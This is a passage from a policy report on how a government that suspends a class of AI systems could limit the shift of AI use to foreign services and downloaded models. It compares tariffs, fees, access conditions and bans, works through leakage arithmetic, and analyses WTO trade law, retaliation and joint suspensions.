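| Tariff | Charges each purchase of a foreign AI service | Tax or customs officials, from the buyer | What each buyer bought abroad, and the price | Buyers declare far less than foreign providers sell |
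| Access fee | Charges the provider for its sales or tokens in the country | The tax authority, from the provider | Where users are and how much they use | Fee revenue falls while foreign use holds steady |
| Access condition | Forbids service by providers that haven't met a requirement, such as an independent evaluation | An AI regulator, through the provider's local representative | Which model each user gets, and how it performed in the evaluation | Unregistered providers gain users |
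| Ban | Forbids all service of the suspended class | A regulator, with help from app stores and payment companies | Which services belong to the class, and who still uses them | Foreign use continues, or downloads of open-weight models rise |

A tariff is the hardest of the three to apply because a foreign AI service never passes through customs, so the buyer would have to declare the purchase. This is realistic for companies, since EU businesses already account for value added tax on many services they buy abroad, but much less so for someone with a €20 chatbot subscription.

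Most tariffs are a percentage of the price, so they would add least to the cheapest services and nothing to free chatbots. Suppose a suspended domestic service cost €10 per million tokens, and two foreign services cost €10 and €2. A 50% tariff would raise the foreign prices to €15 and €3. Users who switched to the €3 service would still pay 70% less than they did before the suspension.

A flat charge of €5 per million tokens would raise the cheaper service's price to €7, which is a much stronger deterrent. But officials would need to know how many tokens each buyer used. The provider has that figure and the buyer may not, so charging the provider makes more sense.

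### Digital services taxes and token taxes

The UK has charged online companies in this way since April 2020. According to the UK government's *Digital Services Tax Review Report* (2025), companies pay 2% of the revenue they earn from UK users of search engines, social media and online marketplaces, wherever the companies are based. A group pays only if it earns more than £500 million a year worldwide from these activities, including more than £25 million from UK users.

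TaxWatch, a British research group, says that the first £25 million is exempt and that the tax does not cover streaming or cloud data services. A search company with £125 million of UK revenue would therefore pay 2% of £100 million, or £2 million. A government that wanted to tax AI subscriptions would probably have to write a new tax, but it could copy much of how this one works.

Collection of the UK's digital services tax has worked well so far. Companies work out where their users are from information they already hold, and each corporate group files one return a year. The tax authority reports no avoidance or fraud and no extra difficulty with companies based abroad. The tax cost £6.3 million to introduce and raised £808 million in 2024–25. It raised £944 million the following year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Companies Pay £944 Million in UK Digital Services Taxes* (2026). Bloomberg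 Tax's *Share of Non-US Companies Paying UK Digital Services Tax Rises* (2026) counts 32 payers that year, so the average bill was almost £30 million.

This record is based on a low tax rate and a small number of well-known companies. The government was also reviewing its own tax. The UK's public spending watchdog had advised the tax authority to plan for companies that refused to engage, particularly those with no UK presence, but the authority has never had to use its plans. A company would have far more reason to refuse a fee large enough to deter its customers.

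The UK tax also hasn't visibly reduced use. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of people using social media rose from 88% to 96%, and the share using online marketplaces from 81% to 90%. The tax was meant to raise money rather than discourage use, and use might have grown faster without it. But few users would leave over 2% of a €20 subscription, which is 40 cents.

*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a token tax on AI, which adds a percentage to the price of tokens when the provider bills for them. At a rate of 10%, a provider that bills $1 owes the government $0.10. The money goes to the country where the customer is, wherever the model runs, so a provider can't avoid the tax by moving its data centres. The tax is meant to replace revenue that governments would lose if AI took over paid work.

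The cloud company that runs the model would check the provider's figures in up to three stages:

- It compares the number of tokens the provider reports with its own logs.
- If that fails, the provider pays a standard amount based on average use of that type of model, much like a CBAM default value.
- If that fails too, the provider must show outside auditors how the model generated its answers.

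Irwin and colleagues concede that researchers have not yet solved the technical problems in the first two stages, so for now a government would need the third. Providers can under-report their tokens because outsiders can't see all the tokens a model uses while reasoning. Companies may also resist the third stage to protect their trade secrets.

The cloud company may also be abroad, in which case the government couldn't order it to keep logs and might have to rely on the provider's own figures. That would be a serious weakness under a suspension. Even a domestic cloud company's records would be hard to handle. *Beyond Training* notes that requests to AI models are numerous and small, that software often generates them, and that monitoring them intrudes on users' privacy.

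The token tax would also exempt AI that businesses use to produce something else. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) similarly argues that good AI taxes must distinguish final services from productive investment. The exemption makes sense for a tax meant to raise money without discouraging investment. But an access fee with the same exemption would not apply to software companies, which may be among the heaviest users of a suspended service.

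Any fee also requires a definition of AI use. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a search engine whose results indirectly produce training data, and asks whether the electricity behind those results counts as AI-related. The paper also notes that taxes can pay for oversight. A small fee on permitted foreign services could fund evaluations and enforcement even if it deterred nobody.

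### Access conditions and bans

The EU AI Act is the best-developed model for setting conditions on foreign AI services. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) explain in *Red Teaming AI Policy* that the Act can reach companies outside the EU because it applies when a provider puts a system on the EU market, an organisation based in the EU deploys it, or people use its output in the EU. Providers from outside the EU may have to appoint a representative there, which gives regulators someone within their jurisdiction. Customs representatives provide the same benefit under CBAM.

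Penalties reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue. Estimates of compliance costs run up to €400,000 for some systems. This fixed cost is trivial for a large provider but could keep a small one out of the market.

Under Article 93 of the Act, the European Commission can also ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine a provider that doesn't comply. A suspending government could let foreign providers keep offering systems outside the suspended class if they appointed a representative and submitted their models for evaluation, and its regulator could exclude any provider that refused.

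Such a condition works only if the regulator knows which model users are getting. Irwin and colleagues discuss providers that secretly replace an expensive model with a cheap one. Under a suspension, a provider would be tempted to do the reverse and offer a suspended model under the name of a permitted one. Inspectors could look for this by opening ordinary accounts and setting tasks that the permitted model is known to fail.

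Governments have already banned or restricted some foreign AI services, mostly because of worries about data. In early 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. South Korea's authority had new downloads of the DeepSeek app suspended for more than two months, but people who had already installed it could keep using it. A suspension that only blocked new downloads would therefore miss the most established users.

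On 19 October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and any tools other companies had built with them, according to Khaleej Times' *US bans use of China's DeepSeek by government agencies* (2026). The department said using them could send sensitive data to China. The order doesn't cover the armed forces or intelligence services.

Global Times' *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* quotes an analyst who expects little effect on the wider use of Chinese models, because anyone can run them independently. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in saying so, but the analyst's point is sound. The order controls only what government agencies may use, so private American users can carry on as before. It is also unusually easy to enforce, because the government owns the devices and signs the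 contracts. It therefore provides little evidence about whether a ban covering a whole population would work.

China came closer to suspending a whole class of AI services. *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a rule that took effect in July 2026 forced ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to withdraw their AI companion apps. Foreign companion apps would be the obvious substitute. But China already blocks many foreign online services, so even if someone measured the leakage rate there, it would be a poor guide for a country with an open internet.

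The EU has debated a broader exclusion, based on where a provider is headquartered. Barczentewicz (2026) argues in *Build AI, Don't Block Access* that shutting out foreign cloud and AI providers would mainly hurt Europeans, because computing capacity is scarce and they would easily find other customers, while European companies would lose the best models. The International Center for Law & Economics, which published the brief, receives money from companies, including some with a stake in the question.

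Some of that harm would be deliberate under a suspension, because the government wants people to stop using the suspended systems. Barczentewicz's argument is stronger against a ban based on nationality, which would also block foreign services that the suspension permits. The government can avoid blocking those services by banning a class of systems, whoever provides them.

### Why equal treatment leads to a ban

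CBAM matches a cost that EU producers pay, and both EU and foreign producers can still sell their goods. Under a suspension, domestic providers can't sell at any price, so the equivalent measure is a ban on foreign services of the same class.

An access fee would let foreign companies sell AI services that domestic companies may not sell. Suppose a suspended domestic provider's customers each paid €20 a month, and the government charges foreign providers €5 a month per customer. A foreign provider could take over those customers at the same price and keep €15 a month from each after the fee. The domestic provider would then have a strong reason to move abroad, pay the fee and win its customers back, which is the relocation the government wanted to prevent.

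The government could fix this by letting domestic companies operate if they paid the same fee. That would be fair, but it would replace the suspension with a tax on AI. A tax may suit a government that wants people to use less AI, and it would make a border charge workable because the charge could match what domestic companies pay.

Bornstein and Bedi's cap would also allow a charge of this kind. If domestic companies received free allowances for 90% of their computation and bought the rest, a foreign provider could pay the allowance price on 10% of the computation it used to serve domestic customers. This is an inference, as Bornstein and Bedi don't propose a border charge. Officials would have to know how much computation the foreign provider used, which is harder to check than its sales.

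### How high a fee would have to be

A fee can deter use only if it exceeds the user's net benefit from the service. Suppose a user values a foreign AI service at €200 a month and pays €20, for a net benefit of €180. If the provider passes on the whole fee, the user will give up the service only if the fee is above €180. A fee of €100 would raise money without reducing use.

The user may also be able to evade the fee. If evasion costs €15 a month in money and trouble, the user will pay a fee below €15 and evade a higher one. A fee of €200 would then neither deter the user nor raise any money, because the user could still get a €200 service for €35. In general, use stops only if:

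F > V − P and E > V − P

F is the fee, E is the cost of evasion, V is the value of the service to the user and P is its price. Raising F achieves nothing if E stays low.

The figures are invented, but their ratio is plausible for some businesses. Barczentewicz cites an estimate by the consultancy SemiAnalysis that the gains from the best AI models can be five to ten times the cost of the tokens. If a company gets €100 to €200 of value from €20 of tokens, a fee would have to exceed €80 to €180, or four to nine times the price, to stop it from buying them. The UK's digital services tax, by comparison, is 2% of the price.

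The table shows how three users would respond. Each pays €20 a month, and evasion costs €15 except in the last column.

| Value of the service to the user | Fee of €10 | Fee of €50 | Ban | Ban, if evasion costs €100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €25 | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| €60 | Pays | Evades | Evades | Stops |
| €200 | Pays | Evades | Evades | Evades |

A fee first removes the users who value the service least. A ban works no better than the €50 fee if evasion is easy and carries little risk, so the difficulty and risk of evasion matter more than the choice between a high fee and a ban. Evasion is likely to be much harder and riskier for a bank, which has auditors and could lose its licence, than for a student. A government can make evasion harder by holding providers responsible for keeping out users in its territory, provided that they have local revenue or staff it can act against.

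Providers might also absorb part of the fee. If a provider charges a customer €20 a month and spends €8 on serving them, it can absorb up to €12 before it loses money. The customer would then pay only the rest of the fee, so the government would need to set the fee even higher to change the customer's behaviour.

### What a ban would do to leakage

The 100-unit example gives a rough idea of what a ban could achieve. After the suspension, 30 units of use move to foreign services, 10 move to downloaded models and 60 stop, so the leakage rate, L, is 40%.

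Suppose a ban stops 80% of the foreign-service use, or 24 units. If those users give up AI or turn to permitted domestic systems, 6 units remain on foreign services and 10 on downloaded models. The leakage rate falls to 16%. But if half of the blocked use moves to downloaded models, 12 more units remain in use and the rate is 28%:

L = (6 + 10 + 12) ÷ 100 = 28%

The next table gives the leakage rate for other invented assumptions.

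| Share of foreign-service use that the ban stops | No blocked use moves to downloads | Half moves | All moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 32.5% | 40% |
| 80% | 16% | 28% | 40% |
| 100% | 10% | 25% | 40% |

If half of the blocked use moves to downloads, a perfect ban lowers the leakage rate by only 3 points more than a ban that stops 80% of foreign use. Keeping blocked users from downloading models would lower the rate by 12 points. A government might therefore gain more by offering users a good permitted service than by trying to block the last 20% of foreign use.

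Barczentewicz notes that open-weight models work well for many purposes, so many users blocked by a ban on foreign services would probably download a model or use a copy hosted by a domestic cloud company. Those users would lose little from the ban.

A lower leakage rate doesn't guarantee lower risk. Suppose each unit of foreign-service use carries one unit of risk, and each unit of downloaded-model use carries half as much. If half of the blocked use moves to downloads, the ban cuts the risk from 35 units to 17. If downloaded models instead carry twice as much risk as foreign services, perhaps because users can remove their safeguards, the total is 50 units both before and after the ban. An official would have to compare the risks of foreign services and downloaded models before deciding whether the ban's benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

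### Downloads and imports made with AI

Downloaded models escape all four measures because the user deals with a foreign supplier at most once, usually for free, and can then run the model for years without contacting anyone abroad. There would usually be no payment to which a tariff could apply. A ban on downloads could cover new models, but not copies already in the country.

Irwin and colleagues call self-hosted models a core problem for their token tax, because no cloud company counts the tokens. They suggest research on an international register of advanced AI chips and on ways to monitor the chips. A register might help officials find a company with a large private data centre, but it would miss small models that run on ordinary computers.

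Suspended AI can also enter the country through other products. For example, a foreign architect could use it to draw plans for a domestic client, or a foreign manufacturer could use it to design a pump for export. Neither the client nor the pump's importer would be buying an AI service.

This leakage is easy to overlook. Suppose a domestic design firm stops using AI because of the suspension and loses orders to a foreign firm that still uses it. The official would count the domestic firm's use as stopped, although some of it has moved abroad with the orders. If 6 of the 60 units counted as stopped have moved abroad, the leakage rate after the ban rises from 28% to 34%.

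The EU plans to deal with a similar problem, machines made from foreign steel, by extending CBAM to more finished goods. This would be much harder to do for AI. An inspector can weigh the steel in a pump and estimate the emissions from making that steel, but can't reliably tell from the pump what software helped design it. The government would have to rely on declarations from foreign firms, which it could seldom check.

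The EU AI Act covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. That could plausibly include a system that calculates credit scores abroad for a European bank. It is much less clear that the Act would cover a chatbot that gave an engineer some help in designing a pump used in the EU.

A government has more control over its own purchases. The American order against DeepSeek extends to tools that other companies made with DeepSeek's models, so agencies will need to know which models their suppliers used. Agencies can require this disclosure in contracts and refuse to deal with suppliers that won't provide it. A suspending government could do the same when it buys software and professional services, which would reduce this kind of leakage without requiring checks on every import.

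## Dealing with trade law, retaliation and joint suspensions

A country that restricts foreign AI services may break its trade commitments, and its trading partners may retaliate even if it hasn't. The legal risk depends on whether it uses a tariff, a fee or a ban. If several countries suspend AI together, less AI use can move abroad and fewer governments have a reason to object.

### Tariffs after the WTO moratorium

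For almost 28 years, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promised not to charge customs duties on "electronic transmissions". Ministers first agreed to this e-commerce moratorium in May 1998 and usually renewed it about every two years. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) explains that the moratorium was politically important but not legally enforceable, because it wasn't part of any treaty on which WTO panels can rule. Still, no member charged such a duty while it lasted.

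The moratorium became more controversial as trade moved online. Governments that once collected duty on imported books and films collect nothing when people download them, and some developing countries also wanted to be able to protect their own digital companies. In 2024, ministers agreed that the moratorium would end by 31 March 2026.

They failed to renew it at their conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, that month. The United States wanted an extension to the end of 2030, while Brazil and Türkiye wanted two years. According to the American account, USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), 164 members accepted the longer extension, and Brazil and Türkiye blocked it. Türkiye said in May that it would no longer block a temporary extension. But Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that a two-day meeting, apparently the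 one of 5 and 6 October 2026, ended without a decision on the moratorium.

Many members have made narrower promises that don't depend on the moratorium. Sixty-seven of them agreed in March 2026 on interim arrangements to apply an Agreement on Electronic Commerce, which permanently bans customs duties on transmissions between them.

The agreement's status within the WTO is in dispute. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that in July the United States and Brazil joined the countries questioning it. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that in October the United States denied that the WTO's director-general had authority to act as the agreement's depositary, the official who holds the text and records who has joined. The EU defended her. A ruling against her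 would be awkward, but it wouldn't obviously release the 67 members from their promises to one another.

A group of 23 members also pledged not to charge one another such duties from 8 May 2026. Several US trading partners have made permanent commitments in bilateral deals, which Jose says the United States sought by threatening higher tariffs on other trade.

A government considering a tariff on AI services therefore has to check what it has promised each trading partner. If it has promised duty-free treatment to Singapore but not to India, it also has to decide where a service comes from. An American company might run a Chinese open-weight model in an Irish data centre, and customs practice offers little guidance on which of the three countries is the exporter.

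It should also check for exceptions, because some agreements let a country break the promise for reasons such as security or public morals. Jose warns that members of the 23-country pledge and of some of the American deals may have given up this flexibility.

### Whether an AI service is a transmission

The 1998 declaration never defined "electronic transmission". Jose describes three main readings of the term, and the table applies them to a foreign chatbot subscription and a downloaded model. The AI entries are inferences.

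| What the ban on duties covers | Chatbot subscription | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Only the signal that carries the data | A duty on the content is allowed | A duty on the content is allowed |
| Products that people once bought in physical form, such as films and software | Probably not covered, because it is a service | Probably covered, because it resembles software |
| Everything sent electronically, including the content | Covered, so no duty is allowed | Covered, so no duty is allowed |

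India and South Africa have argued for narrow readings. Indonesia went further and in 2018 created a tariff category for software and other digital goods. It kept the rate at zero and later agreed to abolish the category in a deal with the United States. The United States, Japan and others favour the broadest reading, because almost all the value of a download lies in its content.

The EU has long held that transmissions can include services, and that customs duties don't apply to services. On that view, a customs duty would be the wrong kind of charge for a chatbot subscription, even if the moratorium ended.

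The dispute matters less for countries that have joined the 67-member agreement or the 23-member pledge, because both use the broadest reading. A member that suspended AI could not charge customs duties on AI services from other members.

A government might still be able to charge providers a fee. Jose notes that nobody has settled whether governments could collect a duty on digital services at the border, or whether any such charge would be a domestic tax. A charge on providers' revenue, like the UK's digital services tax, looks much more like a domestic tax. But some of the American deals restrict digital services taxes too, so calling the charge a fee won't necessarily avoid a dispute.

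### What the services treaty requires

The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) contains three obligations that matter for fees and bans:

- **Most-favoured-nation treatment** requires a member to treat services from all other members equally well. It applies to nearly all services.
- **Market access** forbids certain limits, including limits on the number of suppliers. It applies only to services that a member has listed in its schedule of commitments, and members can list conditions.
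- **National treatment** requires a member to treat foreign services no worse than similar domestic ones. It too applies only to listed services.

Members wrote most of their schedules in the 1990s, so the schedules don't mention chatbots. An AI service would most naturally count as a computer service, which many members opened to foreign suppliers. An AI tutor or an AI system that reads medical scans might instead count as education or health care, where governments promised less.

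An access fee for suspended AI services may be easier to defend legally than a ban. If domestic providers can't sell a system at all, a foreign provider that can pay a fee to sell it is treated better than they are, so it has little basis for a national treatment complaint. A fee also doesn't limit the number of suppliers. It is therefore among the legally safest measures, but it also undermines a suspension the most.

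The legal position changes if the government also charges for permitted services. Suppose foreign and domestic companies both offer permitted chatbots, but only the foreign companies pay €5 a month per customer. This treats foreign services worse than domestic ones. A small fee to fund evaluations would be safer if every provider paid it.

A ban is more likely to break the market access rule, as the United States found when it banned online betting.

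### How the United States lost the gambling case

Companies in Antigua and Barbuda took bets from Americans over the internet, which three US federal laws prohibited. Antigua complained to the WTO in 2003. The WTO's highest tribunal, the Appellate Body, ruled on the dispute, known as *US–Gambling*, in April 2005.

The Appellate Body first had to decide whether the United States had promised to open its gambling market. The American schedule didn't mention gambling, but it listed "other recreational services (except sporting)". The United States argued that "sporting" included gambling. But the classification members had used to prepare their schedules put gambling under other recreational services. The Appellate Body concluded that the United States had promised access, even if its negotiators hadn't meant to.

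The next issue was whether a ban is a limit on the number of suppliers. The American laws contained no numbers, and the United States argued that GATS forbids only limits expressed as quotas. The Appellate Body held that a complete ban on remote betting has the effect of a quota of zero. Under the American reading, a country would break its commitment by admitting only ten foreign bookmakers but not by admitting none.

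A quota can break the market access rule even if it applies equally to domestic companies, so the United States needed an exception to justify its ban.

GATS allows measures that are "necessary to protect public morals or to maintain public order". The United States defended its ban on remote gambling by saying such gambling encouraged organised crime, money laundering, fraud and gambling by children. The first panel accepted the aim of preventing these harms but found the ban wasn't necessary, because the United States had refused to discuss less restrictive options with Antigua.

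The Appellate Body overturned that finding. Negotiations might have led nowhere, so the United States couldn't have used them in place of the ban. Antigua needed to identify a less restrictive measure that was reasonably available and would protect Americans equally well. It hadn't, so the Appellate Body accepted that the ban was necessary.

The defence failed at the last step. A country can't use the exception if it applies the measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably, or as a disguised restriction on trade. Another American law, the Interstate Horseracing Act, appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races. The United States replied that the Act didn't override its criminal laws, but it didn't show that the ban applied equally to domestic and foreign companies.

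The United States didn't change its laws to comply. Antigua asked to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year, and in 2007 an arbitrator allowed up to $21 million a year, including by suspending its obligations to protect American intellectual property. The United States also began to withdraw its commitment on gambling, which GATS permits if a member negotiates compensation with the affected countries.

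### Applying the case to an AI suspension

A government that has listed computer services without conditions might later suspend every AI system above a certain capability. The gambling case suggests that this could count as a zero quota, even though the suspension would apply equally to domestic and foreign providers.

The government could argue that it has set a product standard, because any number of companies may still sell less capable systems. That argument is stronger than the one the United States made for its gambling laws, which banned a way of delivering a service, whereas the suspension depends on what the system can do. Nobody knows whether a WTO panel would accept the distinction, so an official should have a defence ready.

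A government could defend a suspension under the public order exception or the exception for measures necessary to protect human life or health. The second may fit better if the government fears that an AI system could help someone make a weapon. The government would have to show that the suspension is necessary, and the complaining country would propose alternatives.

The obvious alternative is an independent evaluation before release. If the government already admits foreign systems that pass an evaluation, it would have to explain why it can't evaluate the suspended systems too. A convincing answer might be that current tests can't reliably detect the danger.

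A panel considers how much a measure contributes to its aim, so leakage also affects the legal case. In the earlier example, a ban on foreign services cut leakage from 40% to 28% when half of the blocked use moved to downloaded models. The government could argue that this reduction is a useful contribution, and the complaining country could reply that users still had access to much the same systems.

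The United States lost at the next step. An order with no exceptions for domestic companies should pass it more easily. The risk comes from exemptions that officials add later. If the order let domestic software companies keep using suspended models internally, or gave a domestic provider an extra six months to comply, a foreign competitor could compare the exemption to the horse-racing law. An exemption for hospitals is safer if they can buy from any provider, foreign or domestic.

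A capability threshold could also discriminate without mentioning nationality. If the best domestic model scored 79 on a test and the leading foreign models scored 81 to 90, a threshold of 80 would look suspicious. The government would need evidence that the danger begins at about that level.

GATS has a separate security exception that lets a member take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including "war or other emergency in international relations". The United States maintains that each country may judge for itself whether the exception applies. In 2019, however, a WTO panel interpreting the same words in the treaty on goods held that it could check whether an emergency existed. A general fear of advanced AI might not qualify, though a crisis between two countries over a cyberattack might.

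A government that expects to suspend AI could instead change its schedule in advance. It must normally give at least three months' notice and negotiate compensation, such as opening another service sector. This process is slow for an emergency but may suit a suspension the government plans to keep for years.

### The WTO case against CBAM

Russia requested talks with the EU over CBAM in May 2025. The EU refused because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, according to EFE's *La OMC crea un panel para dirimir la disputa UE-Rusia*. Russia then requested a panel, and the WTO's dispute body took up the request in July 2026 (EEAS, *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026*, 2026). After a second request, members agreed on 25 September to set up the panel.

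TASS's *Russia appeals to WTO to resolve dispute over EU carbon regulations* reports claims by the Russian economy ministry that CBAM treats exporting countries unequally, treats imports worse than EU goods, and imposes charges above the EU's agreed tariff limits. The ministry also says that free emissions allowances for EU industries are a prohibited subsidy. It argues that CBAM harms Russian producers despite the EU's sanctions, because the charge covers the whole production chain and so affects their sales to other countries.

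The EU says that both measures comply with WTO rules and has agreed to take part in the case. The panel hasn't ruled, so CBAM's legality is still contested. The case could last years. The Appellate Body has been unable to function since 2019 because the United States blocks the appointment of judges, so an appeal could leave the dispute unresolved.

India and the United States are among 18 members that reserved the right to take part as third parties, according to TPM Consultants' *October 2026* (2026). China, Japan and the UK did the same. Third parties can present their views without formally supporting Russia. Neither India nor the United States seems to have filed its own complaint.

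India's main objection to CBAM goes beyond trade law. *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO* (Garg, 2026) connects the dispute to the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which richer countries should do more about climate change. India argues that CBAM ignores this principle by charging exporters from poorer countries the same carbon price.

The United States has pursued its objections mainly in trade talks. In a joint statement in August 2025, the European Commission noted American concerns about the effect on small businesses and promised to work on further flexibility.

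The Russian case concerns goods, so it won't directly settle the law on AI services. Its subsidy claim is especially hard to apply to them because the WTO's subsidy agreement doesn't cover services. A government that gave suspended AI companies a grant to keep their researchers in the country would probably not face the same complaint.

### Retaliation over digital services taxes

Digital services taxes are a closer precedent, because they mainly affect large American technology companies. Section 301 of the US Trade Act permits trade measures against foreign practices that the United States considers unfair. The United States has used it to threaten, and sometimes impose, penalties on countries with digital services taxes. Jose reports that international talks on sharing the right to tax these companies have stalled.

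The pressure has had mixed results. After President Trump broke off trade talks, Canada announced in June 2025 that it would abandon its tax, one day before the first payments were due. The UK still collected its 2% tax in 2025–26. The United States was still trying to restrict these taxes through the bilateral deals with nine trading partners that Jose describes.

The penalties needn't be proportionate to the charge. In a hypothetical case, a country raises €300 million a year from a fee on American AI providers and exports €40 billion of goods a year to the United States. An extra 5% tariff on those goods would come to €2 billion, nearly seven times the revenue from the fee. The country's carmakers might then become the strongest opponents of its AI policy.

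A ban could provoke a stronger response than a fee, since it would cost the providers all their revenue from the suspended systems. Treating domestic companies equally would weaken the claim that the policy is protectionist. But in a country with no leading AI company, almost all the lost revenue would be foreign, however fair the wording of the order. (These are inferences from the tax disputes.)

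The threat of retaliation also depends on who suspends first. If the United States had already suspended the same class of systems, it would have little reason to punish another country for excluding them.

### How much joint action reduces leakage

The carbon models suggest that joint action can lower leakage considerably. In Chen and colleagues' pooled result, leakage falls by about 4.7 percentage points for each extra 10% of world emissions covered, so covering another 10% would reduce their mean leakage rate from 27.3% to 22.6%. When the group is larger, production has fewer places to move to, and more of the foreign companies that gain customers also pay a carbon price.

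Leakage also depends on which countries join. *Assessment of carbon leakage through the industry channel* (Paroussos et al., 2015) modelled leakage from EU climate policy through industrial competition and estimated that the rate would be 28% if the EU acted alone and 3% if China joined.

China causes roughly 30% of world emissions, so the average result from the pooled models would predict a fall of only about 14 points, but the modelled fall was 25 points. China has a large share of world heavy industry, so its joining removes many of the producers most likely to take European customers. Adding countries with the same total emissions that make little steel or cement would presumably help less.

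Advanced AI is even more concentrated, since the United States and China together have about 90% of the world's AI computing power. In the earlier example with 100 units of computing power, an American suspension stopped services that used 30 units, and foreign providers had enough idle capacity to take over only 17% of that use. If China also suspended services that used 6 units, only the 10 units outside the two countries would be left to replace them. With a fifth of those idle, providers elsewhere could take over 2 of the 36 suspended units, or about 6%.

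The figures for idle capacity and suspended use are invented, and the calculation assumes that nobody in the two countries rents idle chips to foreign providers. It also leaves out downloaded models. A joint suspension could stop companies in both countries from releasing new open-weight models, but it couldn't recall those already downloaded.

The last few countries to join may have the strongest reason to stay out. Suppose 40 units of AI use move abroad and spread evenly over ten countries, 4 to each. If nine of them join the suspension and total leakage falls to 8 units, the remaining country's AI industry gains all 8, twice what it gained before. The country also still benefits from whatever safety the others' suspension provides.

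*Climate Clubs* (2015), by the economist William Nordhaus, modelled groups of countries that cut emissions together. Without trade penalties for outsiders, the only stable groups made minimal cuts, but fairly small tariffs on outsiders' goods were enough to sustain a large group with deep cuts. An equivalent penalty for AI would have to cost a country more than it earned from the users it attracted by staying out of a joint suspension.

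### Three ways to treat countries that don't join

A suspending government could exempt countries with an equivalent suspension, restrict imports from countries that fail an international assessment, or stop selling them chips.

| | Exemption for an equivalent suspension | Jurisdictional certification | Chip-export clause in the US bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders lose | Easier access for their permitted AI services | Exports made with AI, and possibly imports of AI chips | American computing hardware for AI |
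| What a country must do | Suspend the same class of systems | Meet international standards for AI oversight | Pass laws comparable to those the bill demands at home |
| Who decides | The importing government | An international organisation | The US Department of Commerce |
| Main gap | Downloaded models | Goods that contain parts from several countries | Hardware from other suppliers |

The exemption resembles CBAM's deduction for carbon prices paid abroad, but steel from a country with a carbon price is still available to import, while providers from a country that has suspended the same AI systems may have none to sell. The exemption could therefore apply only to other things, such as checks on permitted services. Providers from a country with its own suspension might be exempt from some inspections, because their home regulator already makes sure that they don't offer a suspended model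 under another name.

Trade law requires equal treatment of trading partners, so any such exemption could be open to legal challenge. In 1998, in a dispute over American restrictions on shrimp from countries that didn't protect sea turtles, the WTO's Appellate Body objected that the United States had required essentially the same rules as its own. In 2001 it accepted a revised version that asked for a programme of comparable effectiveness. These rulings suggest that an AI exemption would be easier to defend if a country could qualify in another way, such as through a strict licensing system that kept the same models off the market.

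*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes the second approach. A new international organisation would set minimum standards for civilian AI and certify jurisdictions whose regulators enforce them. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions by law, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to those jurisdictions. Similarly, in civil aviation, a country can restrict airlines whose home regulator falls short of international safety standards.

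Certifying jurisdictions would make border checks easier for goods designed using suspended AI, because a customs officer would only need to know where a pump came from, not what software helped to design it. But a pump maker that had never used AI would lose its export market if its government failed the assessment. The officer would also still struggle with a pump assembled in a certified country from parts designed elsewhere.

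The scheme certifies oversight, so a country could qualify without suspending anything. To support a joint suspension, the organisation would have to make the suspension one of its standards. It would also need enough members to make exclusion costly. If only three small countries joined, an uncertified exporter could sell elsewhere.

### The chip-export clause in the American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill on 25 March 2026 to stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres in the United States. Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the halt would last until Congress passed certain laws and expressly ended it. Those laws would have to require the government to review and approve AI products before release, ensure that workers share in the economic gains, and set conditions for new data centres on electricity bills, the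 environment, local consent, subsidies and union jobs.

Existing data centres could keep running and companies could keep selling AI services, so this isn't an AI suspension. But it could cause similar leakage if companies built their next data centres abroad. Section 4 addresses this by requiring the Commerce Department to ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training or running AI at scale, to any country without laws "comparable" to those the legislation calls for at home.

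*Sen. Sanders and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez introduce data center moratorium bill* (Keegan, 2026) describes this clause as a ban on exporting advanced AI chips, but the text covers all semiconductors and products that contain integrated circuits, including computers, networking equipment and storage, if they are for these uses. A press article on Sanders's website, *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, says the ban would include China. The text names no country, so this is a prediction of how officials would apply it.

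The sponsors also describe the test differently. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Bernie Sanders, 2026) refers to countries without safeguards for safety, workers and the environment. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) refers to "equivalent" safety and environmental laws. "Equivalent" sounds stricter than "comparable", and this description omits protections for workers.

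Under all of these versions, other countries would need comparable laws to get American hardware, but they would not have to stop building data centres. A country with such laws could build as many as it liked, while a country without them would be cut off from the hardware even if it had halted all construction.

The bill doesn't say how close a foreign law must be to count as comparable. Few if any countries would pass a strict test, which would require them to mandate government approval of AI products, protect workers from displacement and guarantee union jobs at data centres, but a looser test might admit the whole EU because of its AI Act. The Commerce Department would have a great deal of discretion, and other governments would have a reason to bargain over it.

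The timing of the export ban is also odd. It would start the day the bill became law, when the United States would have none of the laws it was demanding from others. The bill also does not end the ban when the domestic moratorium ends. Other countries might call this unfair, though the United States could reply that it had stopped its own companies from building too.

The clause targets leakage through new capacity abroad. A company that couldn't expand in Virginia also couldn't send American servers to a new site in a country that failed the test. The clause wouldn't restrict capacity that already exists there, and Americans could still buy AI services from it. Chinese developers could keep using domestic chips, as Zhipu did for GLM-5.2.

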